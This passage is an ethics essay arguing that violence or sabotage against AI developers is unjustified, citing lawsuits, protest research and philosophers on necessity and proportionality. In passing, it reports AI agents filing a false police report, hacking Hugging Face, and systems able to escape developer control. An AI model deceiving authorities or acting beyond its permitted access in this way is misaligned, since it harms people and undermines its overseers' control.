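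Force is necessary only if nothing less harmful would avert the threat. Defenders rarely know for certain what will work, so the philosopher Seth Lazar compares risks in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). On his account, defenders may choose a more harmful option only if the extra protection they can expect from it, given their evidence, justifies the extra harm. A victim may therefore shoot if a taser would be much less likely to save her, but not if it would work just as well.

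### Lawful ways to stop a developer

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A public nuisance harms a whole community, as when a factory pollutes a town's river.

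According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful: building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

Much of the evidence comes from the developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Amodei's 25% estimate and Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance. It also describes recent incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

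The nonprofits want an injunction barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also bar them from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable systems on its own. The companies could apparently keep selling their existing models.

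By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. The nonprofits could lose. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted this argument from a doctors' association in 2023. A judge might still think that freezing an entire industry is a job for legislators.

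Other cases began with claims of past harm. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By September the state was asking for control over future models.

| Who is acting | What they want | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Motion pending in mid-November 2026 |
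| Eight other states | Financial penalties, and no self-improving OpenAI models unless the company can ensure they share human values | Sued in October 2026 |
| Four nonprofits | No systems more capable than those of 12 November 2026 at five developers | No ruling by 13 November 2026 |
| Members of Congress | Government power to evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones | Bills proposed, none passed by early December 2026 |

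Congress has not regulated AI, but ABC News notes that this may change now that the Democrats have won control. Campaigners also put pressure on the companies directly. In September 2025, for example, protesters endangered only themselves when they went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London.

### When the law may be too slow

Lawsuits, legislation and protest may all fail. Lawsuits can take years, and a victory in court will come too late if superintelligence arrives first. Congress may pass a weak law or none, and a company can ignore protesters.

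This is a good reason to want faster courts and stronger laws, but it doesn't make violence necessary. Force is necessary only if it would do something that milder means can't. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments ban it, gives the example of a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the child, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. Similarly, being sure that every lawsuit will fail is no reason to think an attack would work.

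Courts can also issue temporary orders within weeks, before a final judgment, when waiting would cause irreparable harm. Claims Journal reports that after Florida filed its motion, a spokesperson for OpenAI said that training of its strongest models was on hold and would restart only once more safeguards were in place. The Hugging Face hack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to pause, so the pause can't be credited to the motion alone. But it shows that a leading developer can stop without anyone attacking it.

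### Proportionality and the eight billion

Proportionality compares the harm that defenders do with the harm they avert. Philosophers often divide it into two tests. Narrow proportionality limits what defenders may do to people who are liable to some harm. For example, you may not kill someone to stop him from breaking your arm, even if nothing else would stop him. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable, such as bystanders, and it is much stricter. AI staff are not liable to defensive force, so harm to them has to pass the wide test.

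The number of lives at stake, here eight billion, affects whether violence is proportionate only if the violence would reduce the risk. This is because proportionality weighs the harm an act does against the harm that the act itself can be expected to prevent. If the risk of everyone's death is 10% both before and after an attack, the attack has prevented no expected deaths, and even a minor injury is disproportionate.

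### Why violence would not reduce the risk

Defensive force must also have a reasonable chance of success. This condition is controversial because people sometimes seem entitled to resist even when they cannot succeed. The Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 knew they could not defeat the German army, and hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to fight. The philosopher Daniel Statman (2008) suggests that such victims may still be defending their honour.

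That exception does not apply to someone who wants to attack an AI developer. The ghetto fighters were resisting men who had come to deport and murder them, whereas an AI engineer is not attacking anyone. The attacker's aim would be to prevent a catastrophe, so the attacker needs some reason to think that violence against the engineer would prevent it.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that using force against individual AI researchers or companies wouldn't prevent superintelligence, because a ban has to work everywhere. If the head of one laboratory disappeared, the company would appoint another. If a whole company closed, its researchers would find new jobs, and its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Yudkowsky thinks that if one researcher never made the next discovery, somebody else would make a different one within months.

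A few months could still be valuable if people used them to make AI safer, so the replacement argument is not enough on its own. In *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, the economist James Miller argues that violence would also make the danger worse. Leaders who feared for their lives might hurry to finish. Companies could cite security to justify cancelling outside audits and classifying their research, and might treat employees who raise concerns as possible threats. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret meetings run by defence agencies. Miller also expects that China, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would stop talking to any movement associated with it, and that this could end the best hope of an international agreement.

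Miller gives no data for these predictions. It is plausible that frightened companies would become more secretive, but less clear whether their leaders would speed up their work or spend the year improving security. Still, the burden is on the attacker to show that violence would help, and these possibilities make that much harder to show.

Even a slight loss of public support could outweigh any gain from an attack. Suppose there is a 10% risk that all 8 billion people die, and campaigners have a 2% chance of winning rules that would halve it. Their work prevents 8 million expected deaths. If an attack lowered their chance of winning to 1.9%, it would add 400,000 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who thinks the stakes are enormous has an especially strong reason not to endanger the lawful campaign.

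### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas, who they say also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. As of July, a preliminary hearing was scheduled for 19 August.

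If the aim was to slow AI down, there is no sign that it worked. Three months later OpenAI's agents were capable enough to hack Hugging Face.

Yudkowsky and Miller both take the danger of extinction seriously and argue publicly against violence. Miller fears that a single act would "likely permanently brand the entire movement as extremist". That fear now looks too pessimistic. The AI Policy Institute's June poll, taken two months after the attack, still found strong support for controls on AI, and senior executives signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. But one attack by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic is a weak test of Miller's prediction, and people might react very differently to a series of attacks by campaigners.

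### What research on protest has found

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* says that statistics favour nonviolent movements but cites none. The research mostly supports this claim, but it covers causes very different from AI safety.

In *Social Movement Strategy (Nonviolent vs. Violent) and the Garnering of Third-Party Support* (2021), Nima Orazani and colleagues combined the results of experiments in which participants read about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some invented, and then said how favourably they viewed the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Violent protest had no clear effect in either direction, with an estimate of −0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. These experiments measured opinions, which may fade and may never change a law. Reading about a riot is also different from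 learning that someone has tried to kill a named person.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Part of the gap may exist because people take up arms in situations that are already harder to win. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute much of the nonviolent campaigns' success to the large number of people who joined, an advantage that a lone attacker lacks.

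Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines a case closer to ordinary democratic politics, the Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which kept some people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. The violence probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, who were promising law and order. This is good evidence that violence can backfire, though it comes from one election in an unusually turbulent year.

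The best comparison for attacks on civilians may be Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). Abrahms examined 28 groups that the American government had listed as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved about 7% of their policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did especially badly. Many of these groups made demands that no government would readily grant, such as the destruction of a state, so their failure rate may exaggerate how ineffective attacking civilians is.

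There is also some evidence that radical tactics can help a movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that when one faction of a movement used radical tactics, support for its moderate faction rose, probably because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. But participants knew which faction had done what, and the public often doesn't. Even if radical tactics do improve the moderates' image, that falls far short of averting a threat, which is the purpose of defensive force.

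### Sabotage as defence of others

Some philosophers think activists may use force against property. Alexander Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, defends "ecotage", the destruction of property for environmental ends. He argues that large oil companies are culpable aggressors because they have long known that their products do severe harm, could have avoided much of it, and lobbied against the alternatives. He concludes that their victims, or people acting on the victims' behalf, may damage the companies' property in defence if doing so is effective and proportionate.

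Arridge claims only that such sabotage is pro tanto justified, meaning there is a reason for it that other reasons may outweigh. He accepts that danger to bystanders, a public backlash or higher fuel prices for the poor could make a particular act wrong.

Arridge also replaces necessity with a weaker "efficacy" condition. Suppose you can stop an attacker either with a hard blow or, because he happens to be very ticklish, by tickling his cheek with a feather. The feather would do less harm, but you could hardly know that it would work. Arridge concludes that defenders need not choose the least harmful option if it is unlikely to succeed or if they could not be expected to know about it. He suggests that sabotage might therefore be permissible even if peaceful protest would in fact have been enough.

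The feather example does not require such a large change. Lazar already judges options by the defender's evidence, so his version of necessity also permits the blow. And everyone knows that lawful action against AI developers is possible through courts and elections, unlike the attacker's secret weakness for feathers.

AI does not meet Arridge's conditions, even for force against property. Fossil fuels are already doing harm through a well-understood mechanism, whereas informed people disagree about whether frontier AI will cause mass death at all. Many developers sincerely believe their work lowers the risk, so it is harder to call them culpable aggressors. Sabotage would also have to be effective. Closing a pipeline stops the oil it carries, and every tonne of carbon that stays in the ground reduces warming a little. Halting one AI company's work would not reduce the danger proportionately,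 because other companies would continue.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that hospitals and emergency services share data centres and cloud providers with AI companies, so damaging them could also kill people who have nothing to do with AI. Arridge does not defend violence against people either. The strongest support for his argument that sabotage is proportionate is that a company can replace a pipeline, unlike an employee's life.

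His measure of proportionality is also flawed. He weighs one pipeline against the wellbeing of countless future generations, but sabotaging it would prevent only a small part of the harm to them. The sabotage should be weighed against that part alone. An attack on an AI developer may prevent none of the harm, or add to it.

### Who may use force

Laws also rely on force, since a company that defied an injunction could eventually face fines, seizures and arrests. Someone might therefore ask why a judge may use force to stop a training run if a frightened citizen may not.

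Yudkowsky answers that good laws make force predictable and avoidable. A taxpayer knows that she won't go to prison if she pays what she owes. If a government banned certain training runs, an engineer could avoid punishment by working on something else. She can't protect herself this way from private attackers, because she doesn't know who they are or what would satisfy them. One might attack anyone who trains large models, and another might also attack safety researchers.

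Lawful force needs fair procedures as well as predictability, because a dictator can publish cruel laws and enforce them reliably. A court hears the developer before it decides, has to give reasons, and can lift its order if the evidence changes. Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* that people should not be judges in their own cases because they favour themselves and their friends. A person who fears for his children's lives is similarly poorly placed to decide alone whether somebody else should die.

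States can misuse force too. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to supervise the chips used for advanced AI, and he accepts that governments might have to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed. Such an attack would raise the same questions as Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor, particularly if the country concerned had never signed the treaty. His proposal would need its own justification, because a government's order is not enough to justify an attack. But the proposal does not permit private people to use force.

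A harder objection is that institutions sometimes fail so badly that people may resist them, as Locke himself believed. On this view, if AI companies had bought the government, citizens would have nobody else to turn to. The companies do have a great deal of political influence, but American courts are hearing cases against them, states are suing them, and voters have just changed who controls Congress. Losing a lawsuit or an election in such a country does not give anyone a right to attack people.

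### Wrong even if it worked

Yudkowsky and Miller mostly argue that violence would not work. This may persuade someone who cares only about results, but the argument would weaken if violence became more likely to succeed, perhaps because one company held a technology that nobody else could copy. It also seems to leave out the main reason not to kill an engineer, which is that she has a right to live.

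The engineer's right to life does not depend on whether her death would be useful. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, even if the operations would certainly succeed. Neither the visitor nor the engineer has done anything to forfeit the right to life.

The surgeon would also be using the visitor as a means, which makes the killing harder to justify than the one in the trolley case. When the trolley kills the workman on the side track, his death does nothing to help the other five, who would have been just as safe if the track had been empty. Violence meant to frighten an industry, by contrast, requires a victim, because the attacker uses one person's suffering to send a message to everyone else.

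The public never agreed to let developers gamble with its survival, but it has not authorised attackers to kill on its behalf either. If violence might provoke secrecy or a faster race, then attackers, like the developers they accuse, are imposing a risk on eight billion people, based on their own estimate of the danger and without giving anyone a chance to object. Someone who thinks that Lena and the bus driver in Nairobi should have a say in frontier AI can't consistently leave them out of the decision to use force.

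Many philosophers who believe in rights would allow someone to kill one innocent person, as the lesser evil, if this were certain to save eight billion people and nothing else could. But that example assumes certainty about the threat, the remedy and the alternatives, which nobody has in the case of AI.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky adds a reason to distrust anyone who claims to be the exception. People easily persuade themselves that breaking a moral rule will serve the greater good, and they are often wrong. If someone concludes that he should kill a person for the sake of humanity, he is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a genuine exception, so he should keep to the rule against killing even when he can't find the mistake.
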